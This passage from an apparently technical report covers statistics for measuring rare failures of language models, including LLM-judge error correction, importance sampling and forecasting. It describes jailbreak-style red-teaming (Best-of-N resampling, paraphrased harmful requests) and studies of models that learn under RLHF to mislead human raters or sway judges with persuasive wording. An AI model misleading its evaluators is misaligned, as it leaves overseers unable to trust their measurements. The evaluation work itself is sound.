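The second and third premises favour the tester. If the tests are easier than real use, or come in related groups, then 3/p tests without a failure support a weaker claim than the calculation suggests. Rejecting the premises for either reason therefore strengthens the conclusion.

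However, tests that are deliberately harder than ordinary use can help. Suppose the shop knows that questions about sale items make up 1% of its traffic and cause nearly all its failures. If it tests 3,000 of these questions and finds no failures, then they add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Establishing the same bound with ordinary tests would take 300,000 of them. But the shop has to know which questions cause the failures, and it learns nothing from these tests about the other 99% of questions.

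That leaves two premises for critics to attack, the first, that tests are the only evidence, and the fifth, that tests are too expensive.

### Adding evidence from outside the tests

Other evidence can come from the system's design. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 responses, and a filter misses one in every 10,000 dangerous responses. If the two errors are independent, dangerous instructions reach users once in 100 million responses, although no test had to measure a rate below one in 10,000.

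Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for aircraft, where several teams write versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. They objected that nobody can check the independence assumption at very low failure rates without running the enormous test it was meant to avoid. They cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different programmers apparently found the same inputs difficult, and an unusual prompt might likewise cause both a language model and its filter to fail.

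Developers might also extrapolate from a history of repairs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to under 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the standard for aircraft after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. A developer who stopped earlier would have to assume that the trend continues at failure rates where nobody has observed it. Another problem with language models is that retraining to remove one fault can introduce another.

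Bayesian methods offer a more general way to add evidence. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. If the prior gives every rate from 0 to 1 equal weight, then after k failures in n tests the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), a standard curve for probabilities. After n clean tests, the rate has a 95% probability of being below

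1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three again, but now it is a statement about the probability of the failure rate. An equal-weight prior therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. It also implies that, after n clean tests, the chance that the next N responses are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, the next 3,000 responses have a 50% chance of containing no failures, and the next million have a 0.3% chance.

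A developer usually knows more than this prior reflects. Suppose that before the test, experts believe there is a 90% chance that the chatbot fails only once in a billion responses and a 10% chance that some fault makes it fail more often. The chatbot then passes 3,000 tests.

| Failure rate if the fault exists | Chance of passing 3,000 tests with the fault | Probability of the fault after passing |
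|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 74% | 7.6% |
| One in 100,000 | 97% | 9.7% |

In the first row, the developer ends up more than 99% sure that the failure rate is one in a billion, which would take about 3 billion tests under the rule of three. Fewer tests are enough here only because the prior assumes that no rate between one in 1,000 and one in a billion is possible. If the fault instead causes one failure in 100,000 responses, passing the test barely changes how sure the developer can be that the rate is one in a billion. The Bayesian reply is mathematically correct, but for very low rates it relies on the prior, rather than the tests, to justify the conclusion.

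The best prior evidence for a new version of a chatbot is probably the record of the old one. Suppose the old version gave 3 billion responses without a known failure. If the new version is equally reliable and someone would have noticed any failure, this record is as good as 3 billion tests without a failure. Either assumption may be wrong, as an update can make a model worse and users may not realise that an answer misled them. To allow for this, a developer could count each old response as, say, 1% of a test, which leaves the equivalent of 30 million tests, but there is no obvious way to choose the percentage.

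### When tests are cheap

Butler and Finelli accepted that the fifth premise fails for some systems. They calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet their standard, but one that receives one input a month would need 16 days. The second system needs less testing because it receives so few inputs during a flight that each can have a much higher chance of failure. They didn't think this helped with flight control, which needs about ten inputs a second or more.

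Language models are easier to test in large numbers than aircraft, because developers can run many copies at once without physical trials. Generating three million responses of 400 tokens each, or 1.2 billion tokens in total, would cost $12,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Angell and colleagues collected more than 15 million responses from their five small models, though they consider brute-force sampling infeasible at scale.

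Judging the responses is harder. Butler and Finelli pointed out that a tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. At one minute per response, a person would need about 25 years of full-time work to judge 3 million. Testers therefore use language models as judges. This approach assumes that the judge's errors don't obscure the rare failures it is meant to detect. NAAIMES advises checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

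The tester also needs millions of varied prompts that resemble real use. Jones and colleagues state that their method assumes test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. A company can sample prompts from the logs of an established product, but a new product has no logs. If the company asks a language model to write the prompts instead, many of them may be near-copies of each other.

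Even with a perfect judge and perfect prompts, cheap responses don't solve the problem for the largest deployments, because cheapness is also what lets people use these models billions of times. To keep the chance of any failure in N responses below 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 0.05/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes

3 / (0.05/N) = 60N

clean tests. The developer has to test 60 times as many responses as the deployment will produce, so the testing costs more than the use it is meant to make safe. For a billion responses, that is 60 billion clean tests. A lower price per response makes both cheaper but leaves the ratio at 60.

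Testing can still measure ordinary failure rates. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified, but claims at those levels can still be useful. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For instance, a bank that will accept one wrong fee in 10,000 answers needs about 30,000 tests on independently chosen questions, all without a failure, which is a lot of answers to judge but feasible for a bank.

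## How errors in judging responses distort the estimate

The bank that runs 30,000 tests also has to judge the responses. Another language model usually does this because people take too long. The judging model also makes mistakes, and when failures are rare, these mistakes can easily outnumber the actual failures.

### When false flags outnumber failures

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of failures that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is r, the judge reports

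observed rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of its responses, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 responses we should expect:

| | Failures | Acceptable responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The observed rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are failures. This judge is right about 99% of all responses, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of them.

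The observed rate also hardly changes when the chatbot improves. If its developer removes nine failures out of ten, the true rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the observed rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%.

Missed failures lower the observed failure rate, and false alarms raise it. The two errors cancel out when the true failure rate r equals f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the share of acceptable responses the judge wrongly flags and s is the share of failures it catches. For this judge, that rate is 9.1%. The observed rate is too high for chatbots that fail less often than this and too low for those that fail more often.

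If a judge misses some failures, a test with no flagged responses is weaker evidence that the failure rate is low. For example, if a judge flags none of 3,000 responses, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate at which it flags responses. But if the judge catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.2%.

### How accurate model judges are

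Judges' published error rates vary widely. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe responses (98%), but also 43 of the 314 safe ones (14%), apparently because those responses mentioned a dangerous topic. With those error rates, a model that failed 0.1% of the time would seem to fail about 14% of the time, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

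Other judges mostly err by missing failures. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests responses for human rights violations, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they flagged compliant responses. For Fanar, the ratio was about 14 to 1 under one set of instructions and 20 to 1 under another, but about 5 to 1 when the instructions included a few worked examples. Rewriting the judge's prompt can therefore change a model's measured failure rate.

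A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. A bank should therefore be wary of a judge whose good record comes from tests on violent content.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods of attack, and had a judge called StrongREJECT screen the responses. People labelled 6,642 of the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged and found only 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a selection of responses that was half harmful and half harmless. For some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous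 and still wrong, so agreement among them did not guarantee accuracy.

These responses were harder to judge than average, because StrongREJECT had already screened out the plain refusals that any judge would pass. The other judges would score better on a full set of responses. But an estimate of a rare failure rate depends on the flagged responses, so the 22% is still a serious problem.

False positives distort the estimate more when testers sample many responses and count a request as broken after a single flag. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has up to 10,000 chances to produce a false positive. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

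Angell and colleagues also used StrongREJECT as the judge when they found that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74% of requests in 10,000 tries each. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 acceptable responses, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even for a model that never gave a harmful one. It flagged at least one response to only 18% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false positives can't be that common for every model. Still, some of the 74% may be the judge's errors, a limitation they acknowledge.

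### Correcting the observed rate

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be solved for the true one:

r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the example it gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is exactly right. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small mistake about f has a large effect:

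| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.21% |
| 0.95% | 0.16% |
| 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 1.05% | 0.04% |
| 1.10% | −0.01% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in f more than halves the estimate, and an error of 0.1 points makes it negative.

Testers estimate s and f by having people label some of the responses the judge has labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting the corrected rate with an interval that allows for chance in both the test and the human labels. In their simulation of a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while their recommended intervals did about 95% of the time.

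An honest interval can be very wide, however. When failures are rare, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from f, and with m human-labelled acceptable responses the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/m) / (s − f)

With 1,000 such labels, the margin in the example is 0.7 percentage points, seven times the failure rate. Estimating f to within 0.05 points would take about 150,000 labels. The labellers would find about 150 failures among these responses, and counting them would give the failure rate to within 0.016 points, a much better estimate than the corrected one.

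Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than the same number of human labels used alone, assuming that the judge can label unlimited responses. By their formula, a judge that is right about 95% of failures and 95% of acceptable responses helps only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time never helps. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition for helping. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

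Comparing two chatbots adds another difficulty, because a judge may be more accurate on one than on the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than chance. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, s − f was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. The correction divides by s − f, so at 0.09 it multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. One biology comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model before trusting a comparison, although this requires some of the labels that using a judge was meant to save.

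### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. As *Noisy but Valid* (2026) writes it for a model's failure rate, the estimate is

human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate on the human-labelled ones)

where λ is a weight that the tester chooses. Say people find failures in 4.5% of 1,000 of the shop's responses. The judge flags 5.1% of the same responses and 4.6% of another million. The human sample therefore seems to contain more failures than usual by chance, and with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 4.0%.

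If the judge flags too many responses, it does so in both groups, and the excess cancels on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the judge is biased. But the two groups must come from the same mix of responses. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the human-labelled set has a different failure rate from the rest, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in that case as long as s and f stay the same.

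How much PPI helps depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones. With unlimited machine labels and the best λ, it reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. For rare failures, this is roughly the judge's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are correct. For a sensitivity of 90%, the gains are:

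| True failure rate | False positive rate | Reduction in variance | Same effect as multiplying human labels by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 70% | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 81% | 5.3 |

PPI can therefore help with rare failures, but only if false positives are even rarer. In the middle row, the judge is almost useless, and giving it full weight (λ = 1) would make the variance ten times as large as with the human labels alone.

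In theory, the right λ prevents this, but the tester has to estimate λ from the same few human labels. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 responses contains one failure on average and often none, which is hardly enough to show how well the judge detects failures. *No Free Lunch* (2025) questions the claim that PPI with a tuned weight always does at least as well as human labels alone.

### Responses that mislead the judge

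Every method so far assumes the human labels are correct. That assumption is doubtful for misleading responses, because whatever makes a response convincing to a customer may also convince the judge and the person checking the judge.

Persuasive language can sway models that act as judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added such language to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and all 14 judges tested tended to give those solutions higher scores, though the effect on the most robust judge, GPT-4o, was only 4.2% at most. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that process images as well as text, and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

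The best-known study of human judges is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. People in the study had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long story was right. They accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards, although the model had barely become more accurate. A second version of the training gave a similar rise, from 47% to 70%.

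In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the training. The code had cut the stories so short that at least 86% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that scored the answers during training never received the story. Such training can't teach a model to answer correctly, but it may teach it to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the training no longer rewarded wrong answers. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

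The critique seems right that the study shows little about what ordinary training does. However, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. It also remains true that people given three minutes accepted many wrong answers, even before RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence about training. In it, RLHF raised the share of responses with a top rating to over 80%, but also made misleading language more common, including paltering (misleading people with true statements).

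Suppose a bank's chatbot gives bad advice in 2% of its responses. Half of the bad advice is obvious and half is persuasive. The bank's reviewers catch all of the obvious half but only 30% of the persuasive half, so they measure a failure rate of 1.3%. The Rogan–Gladen correction and PPI will also tend towards 1.3%, however many responses the judge labels, because both assume the reviewers are correct. If an update then makes all of the bad advice persuasive without changing how often it occurs, the measured rate falls to 0.6% and the chatbot appears to have improved.

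Good agreement between the judge and the reviewers would not reveal errors that they share. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) warns of this limitation in comparing its own judge with a human rater.

### The cost of human checks

Having people carefully check a random sample of responses works well for common failures. When failures are rare, a random sample contains mostly acceptable responses, so it makes sense to check the flagged responses first. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that prediction-powered inference (PPI) is equivalent to a method from 1970s survey statistics, a field with a well-developed theory of how to allocate a limited number of checks.

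In the first example, the judge flagged 1,089 of 100,000 responses. At a minute each, a reviewer can check all the flagged responses in about 18 hours and find the 90 real failures. This removes the false positives but doesn't show how many failures the judge missed. If she also checks 3,000 unflagged responses and finds no failures, up to 0.1% of the unflagged responses could still be failures, so the overall failure rate could be from 0.09% to 0.19%. Lowering that upper limit of 0.1% to 0.01% would take 30,000 checks with no failures, or 500 hours. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labels only flagged responses because it considers labelling the others prohibitively inefficient, so it can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

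A minute is also too short to judge a persuasive response. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct three-minute judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one. At $3 each, 30,000 checks would cost $90,000, and the reviewers would still miss many failures if they did no better than those in the study. The study's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Using four people per response would cost $360,000 at the same rate, before paying them for any extra time.

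Reviewers also raise false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly fails 1% of acceptable responses, 3,000 checks will produce about 30 false failures. A colleague can recheck those 30 in an afternoon, but finding the failures the reviewer missed would mean rereading the other responses.

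## Estimating a rare failure on a known prompt

Suppose the shop has deleted its old help page, and its chatbot now gives a wrong answer in only one of 10,000 responses to the question "How long do I have to return my shoes?". The shop would have to sample about 5 million responses to see 500 wrong ones. Importance sampling can require far fewer. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

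### Weighting the responses

Say the chatbot has two possible wrong answers, and the altered version gives both of them far more often than the original does.

| Response | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (correct) | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 60 days | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| 90 days | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

The weight of a response is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. "60 days" is 5,000 times as common in the altered model, so each time it appears it counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. The tester samples n responses from the altered model, has a judge mark the failures, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. If P is the original model, Q is the altered one, and h(r) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

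estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(rᵢ) × P(rᵢ | x) / Q(rᵢ | x)

In 500 responses, the shop should expect about 250 failures. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing that by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct failure probability.

The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. Each response r turns up with probability Q(r | x), so the average is

Σ Q(r | x) × h(r) × P(r | x) / Q(r | x) = Σ h(r) × P(r | x)

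The Qs cancel, leaving the original model's per-prompt failure probability. This works only if the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

In this example all failures have the same weight, so the only uncertainty is in how many occur. That number is around 250, with a standard deviation of about 11, which gives a relative error of 4.5%. With direct sampling, a count of k rare failures has a relative error of about 1/√k, so to match that error the shop would need 500 failures and therefore 5 million responses, 10,000 times as many as with the altered model.

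In theory, the estimate could need even fewer responses. If the altered model always failed, and gave each wrong answer as often as it occurs among the original model's failures, every weight would be exactly 0.0001 and a single response would be enough to calculate the probability. But building that model would require already knowing the probability.

### When the variance explodes

The example depends on the altered model making both wrong answers more common by the same factor. Suppose instead that it gives "60 days" in 49.99% of responses and "90 days" in 0.01%. "90 days" is still five times as common as in the original model, but its weight is now 0.2, more than a thousand times that of "60 days".

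A test of 500 responses then has a 95% chance of containing no "90 days". In that case the estimate is about 0.008%, a fifth too low. The failures that did appear all have the same weight, so the tester would calculate a relative error of 4.5% and have no reason to doubt the result. In the other 5% of tests, "90 days" usually appears once and raises the estimate to about 0.048%, nearly five times the true value. The average over all tests is still 0.01%, but that doesn't make a single test accurate.

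Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If f is the share of the altered model's responses that fail, then

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − f)/f + D/f]

where D measures how unevenly the altered model has amplified the failures. It equals the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. In the first example f is 0.5 and D is zero, which gives the 4.5%. In the second, D is about 200 and the relative error is 89%. If the altered model gave "90 days" only once in a million responses, less often than the original does, the error would be about 900%, twice that of sampling 500 responses directly. And if it never gave "90 days", the estimate would settle at 0.008% however many responses the shop sampled.

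Uneven weights are hard to avoid with long responses, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model gives each token in a 400-token response a probability 1% lower than the original does, the weight grows by a factor of about 56. If each probability is 2% lower, the factor is about 3,200.

Large variation in the weights of the sampled failures is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable. Small variation is much weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable. Yang and colleagues point out that the altered model rarely produces the failures with the largest weights, so those failures are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

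### What five small models did

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had already applied importance sampling to random prompts in small models. Angell and colleagues applied it to random responses to a single prompt. They first sampled directly to find out how many of their 313 harmful requests would ever produce a harmful response.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
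|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models depended on the number of responses sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 responses per request, and to more requests beyond that. Llama apparently has more requests than Qwen on which it fails very rarely, and fewer on which it fails fairly often. A tester who stopped at 100 responses per request would have concluded that Llama was safer, which might be correct for a product in which nobody repeats a request thousands of times.

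They then tried to reproduce the direct sampling results using 1,000 responses per request from an altered version of each model. For most requests, the two estimates agreed closely. Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This reduction is useful, though far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the shop's example, where the altered model was nearly ideal.

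The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If a request produced one harmful response in 10,000, the exact 95% interval for its true probability runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, so agreement with the observed rate is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The comparison also excluded requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000, which were 82% of all requests for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion biases the reference values upward. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 responses, and when it does, the direct-sampling estimate is at least ten times too high.

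Some published estimates are far too low to check by direct sampling. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was five in a trillion. That may be correct, but the altered model could also have missed a more likely way of failing, as in the "90 days" example, and the estimate would look the same.

Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy and hallucination in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. The questions were meant to provoke the failures, because on a typical question the probabilities would have been too small to check. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that exists only in an internet hoax. In another, the user said that nine-to-five work schedules are outdated and asked whether the model agreed. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and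 for coherence, and a response counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no tricks in them. The rewording still changed many failure probabilities by several orders of magnitude. On one request, Phi-4's probability went from about one in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's went from one in 5,000 to 45%.

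These figures compare the original wording with the worst of 25, and the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high. In a separate check on 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues directly sampled 100 responses to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The results show that chance can't explain most of the difference.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, original wording | Worst rewording |
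|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The shop's customers ask about return deadlines in hundreds of ways, so generating 5 million responses to one exact question would be a poor use of money even if judging them were free. Importance sampling may be most useful for making rough estimates affordable across many wordings. Extreme value theory can then use those estimates to forecast the failure probability of the worst wording among many untested ones.

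### Two later tests of the method

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with that of Angell and colleagues. The tests used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in three categories, with five runs of 1,024 responses each. The last column below shows what the binomial formula implies for direct sampling with the same number of responses.

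| Category | Failure probability (10,000 direct samples) | Share of altered model's responses that failed | Error of importance sampling | Error of Liu's method | Typical error of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.3% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 1.9% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.4% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Importance sampling did badly here, probably because the altered model, which is supposed to fail much more often than the original, failed less often in two of the three categories (third column). The result is therefore weak evidence against the method when it is properly tuned, and Liu and colleagues had an interest in a rival method doing poorly. It does show that someone trying to follow a published recipe can end up with an altered model that doesn't help. These failures were also common enough that direct sampling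 would have done about as well as either method, or better.

Their other test is more worrying. They asked a very small model to continue a children's story and counted toxic continuations, which had a probability of about one in 80,000. The estimates had a standard deviation of three times the true probability, slightly worse than direct sampling. The altered model failed often enough this time, in 45% of responses, so the weights must have been very uneven. With equal weights, the 14,336 responses in each run would have given a relative error of about 1%.

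Yang and colleagues wanted rare events whose probabilities they could verify, so they chose the appearance of a particular word within a short text. The model's own next-token probabilities allow a precise calculation of how often that happens, which let them test probabilities as low as one in a billion. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, their version of importance sampling on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, needed about 1,100 responses to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of runs. Direct sampling would have needed 92 million. An estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens daily from one that happens once a year.

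Making the altered model also takes computing time. Even with that included, the method took less than 1/800 of the computing time that direct sampling needs for these very rare words. But for a sequence of three common words that appeared in one text out of 400, it took about 60 times as much as direct sampling. Pushing a model towards a given word is also much easier than pushing it towards, say, every kind of bad medical advice, so the gains may not carry over to the failures that matter.

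### Sampling from the original model

Other methods keep the original model and select among its responses. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use Markov chain sampling, in which each response is a modified copy of the one before. It needs a score s(r) that shows how close a response is to the rare behaviour. For responses of a fixed length, the procedure is roughly as follows:

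1. Take the current response, cut it off at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. If the new response has a higher score, keep it.
3. If its score is lower by d, keep it with probability exp(−λd), and otherwise go back to the old response.

After many steps, responses appear in proportion to P(r | x) × exp(λ × s(r)). With λ at zero, this is the original model's distribution, and a larger λ makes high scores more common. With λ at 1, the chain accepts a response that scores two points lower than the current one 14% of the time. Because the tester knows how the procedure favours high scores, she can weight the responses to correct for this, as in importance sampling. Dorman and colleagues combined runs with several values of λ.

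They tried this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, using one opening and continuations of 100 tokens. One score was a readability formula based on word and sentence length, and the other was the probability of the text itself. For each score they generated about 400 million tokens with the chain and about as many by direct sampling. The 4.2 million direct samples contained few or no texts at the extremes, while the chain reached texts orders of magnitude rarer. Some of the hardest texts to read repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, a failure few people would have thought to test for, and the model gave them a fairly high probability.

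Successive responses in the chain share their beginnings, so a million steps contain much less information than a million independent responses. A chain can also stay near one kind of text and miss others. Dorman and colleagues discarded the start of each run and any runs that had not settled down. Even so, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates at the extremes by nearly their full value, so these are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

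The score is a bigger obstacle because it has to rise gradually as a response approaches failure. A readability score can do this, but a score for whether a deadline is correct can't, because there is nothing halfway between a correct deadline and a wrong one. Yang and colleagues ran the chain on their word test with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method. The chain was accurate for moderately rare words but found no examples of words rarer than about one in 100,000.

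Liu and colleagues' method uses the original model to generate many responses in parallel, pausing them at intervals. At each pause, it copies some of the partial responses that seem to be heading for failure and drops some of the others, adjusting the responses' weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In the story test, its best version did about as well as direct sampling with twice as many samples, a modest gain.

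This method does have an advantage if the tester later changes the definition of failure. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure and reused the old responses. The error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58% because its altered model had concentrated on the most toxic texts and produced too few milder ones. Under the lowered scores, three of the four versions of their own method had errors below 3%, while the fourth's reached 14%. A company that expects to argue about its definition should therefore be careful about reusing responses from an altered model.

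### Access, judges and longer tasks

Angell and colleagues' method alters the model, which requires its weights, so a bank that rents a model from a supplier can't use it. The supplier could run the test and share the results, but the bank would have to trust them. Dorman and colleagues' method needs only the model's responses, as long as the supplier's interface lets a tester write the beginning of a response for the model to continue. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also works without the weights. It splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. For instance, six steps towards more serious behaviour, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million.

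None of these methods corrects the judge's mistakes, and with importance sampling a single mistake can greatly distort the estimate. In the shop's first example, a correct answer has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 250 correct answers, the estimate rises by 0.4 percentage points, to about 40 times the true probability. But a person can recheck every flag in a sample of 500 in a few hours, ideally starting with those with the largest weights.

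The models in these tests were small and answered a single prompt without a long chain of reasoning. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the formula to models that reason before answering, by weighting the reasoning and the answer together. The mathematics is straightforward, but a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and the product of so many ratios could vary enormously. Yang and colleagues' word test went no further than 50 tokens. Testing conversations with several turns also requires a simulated user, and the estimate then depends on how closely that user resembles real ones.

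## Forecasting failures on prompts that were never tested

A team that has measured the failure probabilities of 1,000 prompts may receive another 100,000 next month, and some of those could be far more likely to fail than any it tested. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the highest failure probabilities among tested prompts to forecast the highest among untested ones. The method can give a warning before anyone has seen a failure. Suppose the ten worst of the 1,000 tested prompts have failure probabilities between 0.1% and 1%. If the team samples one response to each, it has only about a 3% chance of seeing a failure among them. But it can use those ten probabilities to estimate how quickly the highest failure probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

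### Extending the line

Say that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. A simple guess is that the threshold keeps rising tenfold, to 0.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000. The next step would be a probability of 10, which is impossible. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

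ψ = −log(−log p)

The score can take any value, and however high it goes, the probability stays below 1. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure p for each of m test prompts and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. A share 1/m of the prompts scored at least as high as the top one, 2/m at least as high as the second, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, through these ten points.
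4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set the share to 1/n, read off the score and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

With only two thresholds, the line in the example simply passes through both.

| Share of prompts | −log p | Score ψ | Failure probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
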